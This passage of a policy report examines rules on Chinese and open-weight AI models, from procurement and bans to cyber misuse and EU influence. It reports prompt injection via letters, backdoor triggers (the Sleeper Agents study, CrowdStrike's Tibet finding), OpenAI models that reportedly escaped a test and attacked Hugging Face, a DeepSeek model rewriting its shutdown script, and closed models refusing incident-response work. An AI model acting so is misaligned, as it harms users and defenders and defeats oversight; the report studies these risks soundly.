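When the ministry needs a cloud service to handle confidential information, it should normally choose one from a government list of services that have passed a security assessment. The assessment covers the cloud platform, and the individual models on it do not need to be registered, so a Chinese model on an approved platform can satisfy this rule. The rule protects the data that officials type in but sets very few requirements for how the model behaves.

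Japan treats DeepSeek's own service with suspicion. The guideline refers officials to a government alert from February 2025, and they must ask the national cybersecurity office for advice before deciding whether to use such a service, even if it is free. It warns that foreign authorities may censor or seize data held on servers abroad. This objection doesn't apply to a copy of the model on a ministry's own server.

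Requiring suppliers to process data domestically can favour Chinese models. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese AI vendor, found that DeepSeek V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B ran entirely in Tokyo, while Anthropic's newest models had no option to keep processing within Japan.

Japan is also trying to create alternatives. In July 2026 its Digital Agency was about to test three domestic models on the government cloud. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus*, reports that a model's development history had become part of the procurement process. A model sold as Japanese may have a Chinese base, as Rakuten AI 3.0 does.

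| Rule | DeepSeek's app and servers | DeepSeek's weights on an agency's own server |
|---|---|---|
| Australian federal direction | Banned | Unclear |
| Victorian guideline | Banned | Allowed if the three conditions are met |
| Pentagon ban, section 1532 | Banned | Apparently banned |
| China FIREWALL Act (proposed) | Would be banned | Would be banned, with software built on them |
| Senate section 1651 (proposed) | Would be banned | Would be banned, with derived models |
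| Japanese guideline | Officials must take advice first | Apparently allowed if the system meets the general conditions |

### A ministry that runs a Chinese model itself

Suppose a ministry runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers to summarise letters from the public. Whether this is safe depends on three separate risks, and running the model locally removes only part of them.

Weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data anywhere. If the ministry checks the software that runs them and blocks outgoing connections, DeepSeek will not receive the letters. These steps address the concern about data leaving the country, which was behind the Australian order and the European and Korean data protection cases against DeepSeek's chatbot.

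The risk returns if the ministry turns the model into an agent that can open files and send emails. Someone could write a letter containing hidden instructions to forward other people's correspondence, and the model might follow them. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely to follow such malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. The weakness is in the model itself, so it remains wherever the model runs. The ministry can reduce the danger by giving the agent access to one letter at a time and no means of sending anything.

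**Hidden behaviour in the weights.** A developer, or someone who tampered with a model's training data, could make the model behave differently when it sees a certain trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

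Researchers have also found evidence of unexpected triggers in a real Chinese model. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt contained nothing politically sensitive, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended the increase, and suggested that it could be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

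Ordinary testing can find faults that occur at random. If a model makes a certain error once in 1,000 letters, a test on 3,000 letters has a 95% chance of finding it at least once:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

The calculation fails for a deliberate trigger, because even 3 million letters won't reveal the trigger unless one contains the right phrase. Victoria's condition on code doesn't help much either, because reading every line of the code that runs a model doesn't show what the weights will do.

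A model that summarizes letters can do only limited damage, especially if officials still read the originals. A rule based on origin makes most sense for software that controls a power station or a weapon, because there a ministry would have to trust the developer.

Running a model locally does not change its political bias. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI checked only for Chinese narratives, so the result can't show which models are most neutral overall.

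Fine-tuning can reduce this bias. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. This also shows much of the censorship was in the weights, not only in DeepSeek's app.

How much the bias matters depends on what the model is used for. A distorted account of Taiwan's status could embarrass a foreign ministry, but a housing office that sorts complaints about damp will rarely encounter one. In the Japanese checklist, the requirement to limit harmful bias is standard only for systems open to the general public. The checklist suggests evidence that includes the AI rules in the developer's home country and the results of bias tests, and a ministry can ask for the same evidence about an American or French model.

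These measurements are of models from 2025, and newer ones may behave better or worse, so a ministry should test the version it plans to use. The ministry in our example could reasonably use the model for its summaries if it keeps the model offline, gives it no power to act and has staff check the results. The Pentagon's rule would forbid this use unless the defence secretary granted a waiver.

### The American debate over a wider ban

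In 2025 a committee of US government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the main American export blacklist. The Trump administration held off to avoid tension with Beijing, as Stan reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Talk of listing Chinese open-weight developers resumed in the autumn over claims that they had distilled American models on a large scale, but the government had not listed them by mid-October, according to Zhou.

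If DeepSeek were listed, American suppliers would need a licence, which is hard to get, before they could sell to it. This would make it harder for the company to buy American technology but, unlike a ban on use, would not by itself forbid an American bank from downloading its weights.

Calls to ban the use of Chinese models grew louder in late July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the release set off a heated argument in Silicon Valley. Supporters of tougher measures can point to a senior State Department official's statement that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. They can also argue that companies that build products on Chinese models depend on a rival country for future versions, and that nobody can test a model for every hidden trigger. If Chinese developers did copy abilities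 from American models, a ban would also deny them some of the reward.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that building stronger American models is a better response than a ban. It compares a ban to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, reduced choice and slowed innovation at home while Chinese cars took over markets elsewhere. It also warns of retaliation and points out that the security of open models is easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them.

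Brookings goes too far in saying that supporters of restrictions offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security. The tests by CAISI and CrowdStrike are some evidence, although they don't show that DeepSeek meant any harm. But a buyer can test any model for resistance to hidden instructions and reject those that do badly, including American ones, so the case for judging models by country of origin rests mainly on faults that tests can't find.

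A ban on Chinese model weights also differs from a tariff on cars, which works because a car has to pass through a port. The ban would bind American hosts, software companies and banks, but a person with a private copy could keep using the model. Companies that obeyed would lose access to the best open models, which are still Chinese.

That may change. Zhou reports that the American start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October, and that Nvidia has put about $800 million into the company. AI companies can also counter distillation without a ban. Anthropic says it cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract from its models, though this had drawbacks for the company and possibly for legitimate users. David Sacks, a prominent adviser to Trump, suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent.

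A broad ban therefore looks like a poor response to the measured risks. Excluding models from a few critical systems is easier to defend, because a hidden fault there could do great damage and the government can check whether its own offices comply.

### How far a government's purchases reach

Governments are large customers, and public procurement is roughly 13% of GDP in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Governments' share of AI spending is much less certain, because few of them report AI spending separately and AI often comes as part of a larger software contract. Public contracts will matter a great deal to a supplier that sells mainly to hospitals and schools, but may not matter at all to one that sells coding tools to start-ups.

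Government purchasing conditions are more likely to benefit other customers if the cost of meeting them doesn't rise with the number of customers. A test for hidden instructions costs the same whether ten customers or ten thousand use the model, so a supplier that has fixed a fault for a ministry will probably fix it for everyone. But providing a separate data centre costs more with every customer, so suppliers are likely to offer it only to those who insist. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched versions of their products for the US government in 2025, which shows that public customers can get terms that others don't.

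A purchasing rule can also affect the rest of a supplier's business. LawAI, a research institute, compares the DeepSeek ban with the defence law for 2019, which effectively stopped the US government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. That law also bars agencies from contracting with companies that rely on such equipment in their own systems, even if the contract is for unrelated work. The current rules on AI models don't clearly go that far. Zhou nevertheless expects American companies with federal customers to use fewer Chinese models, because it is a nuisance to keep them out of one product but not another.

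Public purchasing gives a government the least influence over a developer that gives its weights away. If Chile refused to use Kimi K3, Moonshot would lose no licence fee. Chile could pressure the hosts and software companies that want its contracts, and they might offer another model. To influence Moonshot directly, Chile would need to be a customer whose approval or paid use the company valued.

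### Buying together

Middle powers would matter more to suppliers as a group than individually. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a summary of a June workshop, discusses a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. It concludes that this can work only if a coalition of middle powers agrees on standards for buying and using AI, so that its members can combine their purchasing power.

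Japan's AI procurement guideline is a possible starting point for a common checklist. Japan presented it to the other G7 countries in May 2026 and said it hoped they and others would use it as a model, according to SamSearch's *Japan Sets New Standards for Secure AI Procurement at G7 Meeting* (2026). With a common checklist, suppliers wouldn't have to answer different questions in every country. Governments could also share the cost of tests. If eight countries each needed the same $400,000 evaluation of a model, they could pay $50,000 each.

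The obstacles are mostly political. Each country would gain by accepting a quick, cheap offer while the others held out for strict terms. The US government might see the group as a threat and break it up by offering members separate deals. Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use its bargaining power only once, because suppliers will then look for other customers. Many national AI plans lack both clear funding and technical staff. Countries with their own developers, such as France and Japan, may each want the common standard to favour them.

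A standard that governments agree on would not necessarily improve safety. Stanford FSI finds that most governments interested in AI independence worry about being cut off or exploited, and much less about cyberattacks or other large-scale dangers. The fear of being cut off grew after US government restrictions took Anthropic's models offline in June. A coalition formed for this reason might insist on local hosting and the freedom to change supplier, but ask very little about what criminals could do with a model.

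## Which harms these rules can reduce

How far a rule can reduce a harm depends mostly on who causes it and whether the government can enforce the law against them. An employer with a biased hiring tool and a gang that breaks into hospital networks may be running the same open-weight model. The employer has an address, a bank account and good reasons to obey the law, but the gang may be in a country whose police won't help.

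### Who causes the harm

Much of the harm comes from careless but lawful companies and public bodies. The Rotterdam company might sell its hiring tool without testing it for bias, or the Munich company might release its dosing app too early. Most of the rules described so far apply to them, including the EU AI Act's duties on providers and deployers, Korea's rules on high-impact AI, product liability, equality law and purchasing conditions. Careless companies also gain little by moving abroad, since a Dutch employer that wants Dutch staff must still follow Dutch law.

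Domestic offenders mean to do harm but live where the police can arrest them. They will ignore a duty to register or test a model, so a government has to rely on criminal laws, such as those on fraud, hacking and sexual images. These laws can work even against skilled hackers. Uren reports that in July 2026 two leading members of Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers, each received five and a half years in prison in the UK for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024. Finnish police had arrested another alleged member in April, and Finland extradited him to the United States. The group's key members were known for talking IT support staff into resetting security checks, which no rule on model weights would have prevented.

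Offenders abroad are much harder to reach unless their own governments cooperate. A national rule on AI binds only the domestic companies they use, such as a host, a cloud provider or a repository, and offenders can usually avoid all three.

Some failures are hard to trace because the fault lies in a widely used model and no single deployer can see it. Suppose 2,000 small employers use hiring tools built on the same base model, and each has 25 male and 25 female applicants a year, all equally qualified. The model shortlists 20% of the men and 18% of the women. The average employer shortlists 5 men and 4.5 women, a gap too small to notice. Together, the employers shortlist 10,000 men and 9,000 women, a gap about eight times as large as typical random variation.

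If all 2,000 employers bought their tool from one company, that company could find the gap through the monitoring that the EU will require of providers. If they bought from 100 companies with 20 customers each, the average company would see 100 men and 90 women on its customers' shortlists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone would have to combine the results from all 100 companies to find the gap. A regulator could do this if it knew which products contained the model, or it could test the base model directly.

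Correcting such a fault is also harder with an open model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After outsiders found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because every deployer would have had to replace its own copy. More parties also tend to modify an open model, often in several countries, so it is harder to establish who introduced a fault.

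### A rough estimate

A simple formula helps to compare rules:

share of harm removed = s × c × e × (1 − d)

Here s is the share of the harm that passes through people or companies the rule reaches, and c is the share of them that comply. The effect e is the share of the harm that compliance prevents, and d is displacement, the share of the activity that moves elsewhere.

One rule could require companies to test AI services before offering them to people in the country, and another could require domestic hosts to check customers' identities and refuse to help with cyberattacks. The figures below are illustrative guesses.

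| Term | Careless use in domestic services | Attacks from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Share within reach (s) | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Compliance (c) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Effect when obeyed (e) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Displacement (d) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of harm removed | About 28% | 0.05% |

For careless use, the calculation is:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.28

For attacks from abroad, it is:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0005

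If foreign attackers carried out 10,000 attacks a year, the rule on hosts would prevent five.

The share of harm removed cannot exceed s. Even if every host complied, the rule worked perfectly and no attacker moved elsewhere, it would stop only 5% of the attacks, because the other 95% don't use a domestic host. Doubling inspections would not raise that limit. For careless use, better tests would help more than better compliance. Perfect tests (e = 1) would remove 57% of the harm, while full compliance (c = 1) would remove about 40%.

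The formula treats all harm as interchangeable, although one attack on a power grid could do more damage than thousands of small frauds. It also leaves out harm the rule itself causes, for example by taking useful tools away from defenders.

### Which of the terms have been measured

Researchers have measured none of the four terms directly for either rule, though there is some indirect evidence.

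For attacks from abroad, the closest figure to s comes from Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations deal with cyberattacks. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture Horne gave at the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed that about 75% had links to states. A foreign intelligence service does not need a British inference host, and some of the remaining attackers will have been criminals abroad. The figure makes a low value of s plausible but does not establish that it is 0.05, because it covers only one type of target and does not separate out attacks that used AI.

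The training summaries that the EU requires give a rough indication of c. The AI Accountability Lab counted 39 published and 20 missing, so about 66% of the models had one, close to the 0.7 in the table. But publishing a short document is much easier than testing a product, and most of the summaries were poor. The effect of compliance, e, is the least known of the four terms. Measuring it would require counting a harm before and after a rule took effect, and comparing the change with that in a similar country that had no such rule.

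Civitai's ban on models of real people provides the best evidence of displacement. About 11% of the banned files reappeared on Hugging Face, by the rough estimate given earlier, but that estimate covers files rather than the people who used them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped guide, found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks. Cyberattacks are easier to count than most harms because victims notice when their systems stop working and can report it to an agency. But a job applicant rejected by biased software usually doesn't know about the bias. The rules may therefore do the most good in areas where governments have the least data to show it.

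### Attacks with open models in 2026

The best recent evidence on criminal use comes from the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a 24 November post by three agency officials. They had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs for authorised security testing that let a model look for weaknesses in a network and try them one after another. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the officials attributed the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks to these frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to models that run on a company's servers.

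Artex was the framework attracting the most attention. It was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked a model to find a way in, without explaining how to survey the network or which services to attack. After 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who presented the case, said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui added that even easily available models such as DeepSeek's could be powerful tools with a good framework, and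 that the safeguards on these older models were easy to overcome.

This fits the pessimistic estimate for attacks from abroad. If a rule kept attackers away from open models, they could still use illegal resellers, and a rule for new releases would not affect the older models they already use. Even a large fall in the use of one source might therefore reduce attacks only slightly.

The attacks also suggest that the cost of hardware protects victims less than one might hope, because attackers who exploit flaws that their victims should have fixed long ago can often use a smaller or older model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that misuse of the largest open models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes expensive equipment and expertise. That is probably right.

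It is harder to tell how much additional damage open models have caused. The NCSC's phrase "a marked rise" doesn't show how many attackers used open models and how many bought access from resellers. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). AI-assisted attacks could increase without a similar rise in total attacks if existing attackers are mostly changing their tools. The NCSC had expected this change, judging it almost certain in an earlier forecast that most threat groups outside the leading states would use or repurpose commercial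 and open-source models.

Rules on open models have some effect on less determined offenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that removing a model from a repository is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find a copy. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the first few searches find nothing. This is another reason to expect more from rules aimed at domestic offenders than from those aimed at foreign hackers.

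### Whether restrictions push use out of sight

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to open models can reduce what governments are able to see without making anyone much safer. If a government offers no supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies and providers not bound by Western rules. Activity that could be at least partly audited would then move to places with hardly any oversight.

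The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that some buyers evade the ban, but not what share of them do, and it involves chips rather than models. Gomes also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is more relevant because it concerns a rule on software. But it counts organisations rather than users, so a company where one employee broke the rule counts as much as a company where everyone did. Neither example tracks the users of an open model before and after a restriction.

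Whether a restriction makes use harder to audit also depends on how people were using models before it. Auditors can no longer see what a customer does after moving from a domestic host to a private server, or what an employee does after replacing an approved tool with a personal account. But nobody could audit a company that was already running an open model privately. If a ban leads that company to subscribe to a closed model, the provider can then watch for misuse. Gomes's claim is therefore convincing for rules on hosts and workplace tools, but much weaker for rules on private copies.

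Gomes describes a middle course in which a government combines restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, so that more users stay where someone can audit them. This would suit a country that wants its hosts to check customers' identities, since a small company is less likely to switch to a foreign host if the domestic service is cheap. People who specifically want to avoid oversight would still leave.

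Gomes proposes leaving weights open and building controls into the chips that run them. These chips could confirm what they are running and limit unapproved work. The controls could apply to private copies, which rules for hosts cannot. But older chips lack them, small models run on ordinary laptops, and a government that can check what every chip is doing could abuse that power. The proposal also needs an international agreement and years of new hardware, so it can't help a country that wants to act now.

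### What a restriction costs defenders

Restricting open models can also hurt defenders, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset, which ran code on a server that processes uploads. Over a weekend, OpenAI's escaped models collected passwords and access keys and moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems. They took thousands of actions, some of them decoys.

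The company's staff needed to know quickly which keys the attack had exposed, because a stolen key works until someone cancels it. They first tried closed models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Fortune (2026) quotes the company. They used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, and it reconstructed the sequence of events and separated real damage from decoys. Since it ran on the company's own servers, no stolen keys or attack data went to an outside company.

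Most of the rules discussed so far would not have hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. Requiring developers to publish a training summary places no burden on an incident investigator, and identity checks by hosts don't affect a company that runs the model itself. A ban on Chinese models would have forced Hugging Face to find another open model during the attack or do the work by hand. The ban would not have stopped the break-in, which OpenAI's closed models carried out by themselves after escaping from a test for which OpenAI had turned off their safeguards.

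A restriction with a tiny benefit can easily do more harm than good. In the illustrative case of 10,000 foreign attacks a year, the rule on hosts prevents five of them. If a stricter version also took tools away from defenders, and six more attacks succeeded as a result, the country would be worse off.

One case cannot show how often this happens. Few victims have Hugging Face's staff and hardware, and its business depends on open models. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. Developers of closed models could also solve much of the problem by giving verified defenders a version that refuses less. Uren notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already give leading security companies special access so they can find flaws in important software. A small hospital under attack is unlikely to have such access and can't wait a week for approval.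 Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, and a health ministry could do this once for all its hospitals. Any ban on models by origin should at least exempt people investigating an attack.

### Regulating how people use models

Many opponents of restrictions on open weights want governments to regulate use instead. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to stop abuse. They can see who opens an account, how that person pays and patterns in their requests long before a regulator could. The same weights can be equally useful to a bank's security team and a burglar, so a rule restricting the weights restricts both.

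American law also favours this approach. The main emergency economic powers law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A ban under that law would have to overcome the same exemption, so Stout expects rules on services and transactions to have the best chance in court.

More than 200 companies and investors took a similar position in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026). They accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and because closed models can also fail or be breached. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that depend on open models, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Still,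 Hugging Face's experience supports their point about defenders.

These rules are weak against someone who runs a private copy, because that person has no access provider. Providers also miss much abuse. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The NCSC's warning about illegal resellers is further evidence that providers miss abuse. Regulating use works well against careless companies and partly against domestic offenders, but it gives a country little protection from a capable gang abroad.

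### Controlling what developers release

Supporters of controls on release reply that rules for users come too late. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because by then nobody can withdraw the model. They want stricter conditions for release as models become more capable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping only its top tier of models closed. Researchers and small companies would still benefit from open weights in the two lower tiers, and developers of the most dangerous models could still investigate abuse, cut off users and correct mistakes.

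The strongest technical argument for this approach is that some of the best safeguards must be applied before release. For example, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues describe a project in which filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, but also removed many harmless documents.

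Filtering training data has worked best for broad scientific subjects, such as the biology relevant to weapons, though results vary even there. Casper and colleagues are more doubtful that it can separate two closely linked abilities, such as attacking and defending a network, than that it can remove a whole field. A model that had never learned how attacks work might have been useless to Hugging Face's investigators.

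Developers and governments also disagree about what to compare a new model with. Many prefer to measure "marginal risk", the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. OpenAI took roughly this approach with gpt-oss in 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests, deliberately trained the model to do harmful tasks, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on one test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, but that the best Chinese open models did about as well.

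The comparison is reasonable for a single release, since withholding gpt-oss would have denied criminals little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But small increases add up. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 3%, every developer could call its own contribution minor, yet the risk would have grown by about a third:

1.03^10 ≈ 1.34

A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, because each model would have to pass the same test no matter how many similar models were already public.

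However, controls on release can't take back anything already published. The attackers Loui described were using older models, and a release rule that began in 2027 would leave them with every tool they have now. The rule would also have to bind developers in other countries, which most governments cannot do alone. The case for such controls is that future models could do much more damage than today's. That is a good reason to want them, but a country that only waits for them will be undefended against the present attacks.

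### Preparing for misuse

A government can also accept that criminals will have capable models and make their attacks less likely to succeed. The main advantage is that it can reach the potential victims. In the formula, s then stands for the share of attacks aimed at organisations the government can regulate or help, wherever the attacker is and whichever model they use. Suppose a security rule covers the targets of 80% of attacks, 30% of those organisations comply, compliance stops half of the attacks on them, and 20% of the restricted attacks move to weaker targets:

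0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.096

These figures are also guesses, but they give almost 10%, nearly 200 times the estimate for the rule on hosts. Even with low compliance, protecting victims looks far more promising than trying to control foreign attackers' models.

The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, because the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses. The frameworks also generate a lot of network activity, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now, though later versions might be harder to detect.

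Offline backups can limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In July 2026 a hacker with valid login details wiped Romania's entire land registry database and its backups after failing to extort the agency. Uren reports that property sales stopped because notaries could not record them. There is no sign that the hacker needed an AI model. An offline copy would have let the agency restore its records whatever tools the hacker used.

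The same approach can work in biology. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to order DNA from a company, which can check the order against a list of dangerous sequences. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening because it protects people even when a model's safeguards have failed. A foreign supplier that doesn't screen orders would weaken this protection, so countries still need to cooperate.

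Preparation is slower and less certain than its supporters sometimes imply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI-related risks. Known funding commitments from industry-linked projects were in the tens of millions of dollars, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Johnson reports that the rush to install security patches seems to have caused some of the outages that worried American officials in November.

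Attackers may also stay ahead for some time. Dave Chismon, one of the three NCSC officials, warned in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can accept an agent's failed attempts, but a hospital can't let a defensive agent shut down its systems by mistake. Better network security also doesn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool, so a government still needs rules for careless companies.

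## Whether national rules change what foreign developers release

A government that can't give orders to a foreign developer may still influence it through trade. A company has to follow a country's rules to sell there, and it may then find it cheapest to follow them everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 because many EU rules had spread this way. When the EU required phones sold there to have a USB-C charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide instead of making a separate one for Europe. If the same happened with open-weight models, a small country could benefit from the EU's rules without writing its own.

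### Why free weights are different from phones

In Bradford's account, the effect depends on several conditions. The market must be large, and its government must be willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be impractical or too expensive for companies to make a separate version for that market.

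Some of the EU's requirements for AI models would also affect users in other countries. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, so a change to the training affects every copy. If Alibaba removed material on biological weapons from Qwen's training data to satisfy the AI Office, users in Brazil would get the filtered model too. They could also read any training summary that Alibaba published. But technical documentation that goes only to the EU authorities would not help Brazil.

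Foreign developers can easily leave a market, which weakens a government's influence over what they release. Unlike a phone maker, a developer that only gives weights away loses no sales by pulling out of Europe, and it can do so by adding a sentence to its licence. The file stays in the same repository, where Europeans can often still download it.

However, most large developers earn something from their free models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business, and reports that Moonshot's income from paid access has tripled since it released Kimi K3. The EU can threaten that income even though it can't recall the weights.

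Suppose a developer earns €5 million a year from European customers, would have to spend €1 million a year to comply, and risks a fine of €15 million. If it ignores the rules and the EU catches it, it pays the fine and loses a year's European income. The expected yearly cost of ignoring the rules, in millions of euros, is:

p × (15 + 5)

Here p is the chance that the EU acts against the developer in a given year. Complying is cheaper than ignoring the rules if p is above 5%. It is also cheaper than leaving, which would cost the full €5 million. If the EU could not collect the fine, p would have to be above 20% for complying to be cheaper than ignoring the rules. Berlin's data protection commissioner faced the same problem with DeepSeek.

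A developer with no European income has no financial reason to comply, however likely enforcement is, because it loses no income by leaving. The figures are invented, but they suggest looking for a Brussels effect among developers that sell a lot in Europe.

### Who has complied so far

The early record mostly fits the expectation that developers follow the rules of markets where they do business. The European Commission's first list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in August 2025, included Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. The five companies all release some open weights and sell to European businesses. Meta has a very large European business but refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Because the code is voluntary, Meta can refuse to sign it and still obey the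 law.

MiniMax also fits this pattern. It was the only Chinese provider whose training summary the AI Accountability Lab found in August 2026. When it was preparing in 2025 to list in Hong Kong, it earned most of its revenue outside mainland China, so it had more to lose abroad than a developer that sells mainly at home.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 suggests that the company is less interested in European rules. According to Sharma, the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. That condition would probably disqualify Moonshot from the AI Act's open-release exemption even if K3 were below the systemic-risk threshold.

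The clause may not have put Moonshot at a disadvantage in Europe, though. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens of training. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for the earlier Kimi K2, and developers tend to use more data for each new generation. If K3 is over the threshold, it would not have qualified for the exemption under any licence.

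### DeepSeek's new release policy

The most important change by a Chinese developer came on 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, explains that DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas of risk and put it into one of three tiers:

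- L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may release their weights after its usual safety assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need a further analysis of unacceptable risks, strict safeguards and approval.
- L3 models match or exceed the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release their weights only if tests show that the remaining risk is comfortably below its limits.

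An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights in the two higher tiers. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it may invite outside experts.

Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it will test the model without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters don't come with the download. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that about a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for its online service and for publishing weights, so it could sell access to a model without publishing its weights.

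Parts of the policy resemble EU rules. DeepSeek calls it a policy on "systemic risk", which is the AI Act's term. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code of practice lists almost the same four risks for providers to assess, but adds radiological and nuclear risks to the chemical and biological ones. DeepSeek also published the policy four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

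But the policy also has a good domestic explanation. It cites unacceptable risks, or "red lines", from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it appeared seven weeks after the Chinese government proposed controls on AI exports. European ideas may have reached DeepSeek through the Chinese framework, or both may have drawn on the same research. The policy would be better evidence of a Brussels effect if DeepSeek had also signed the EU code or published a summary of its training data.

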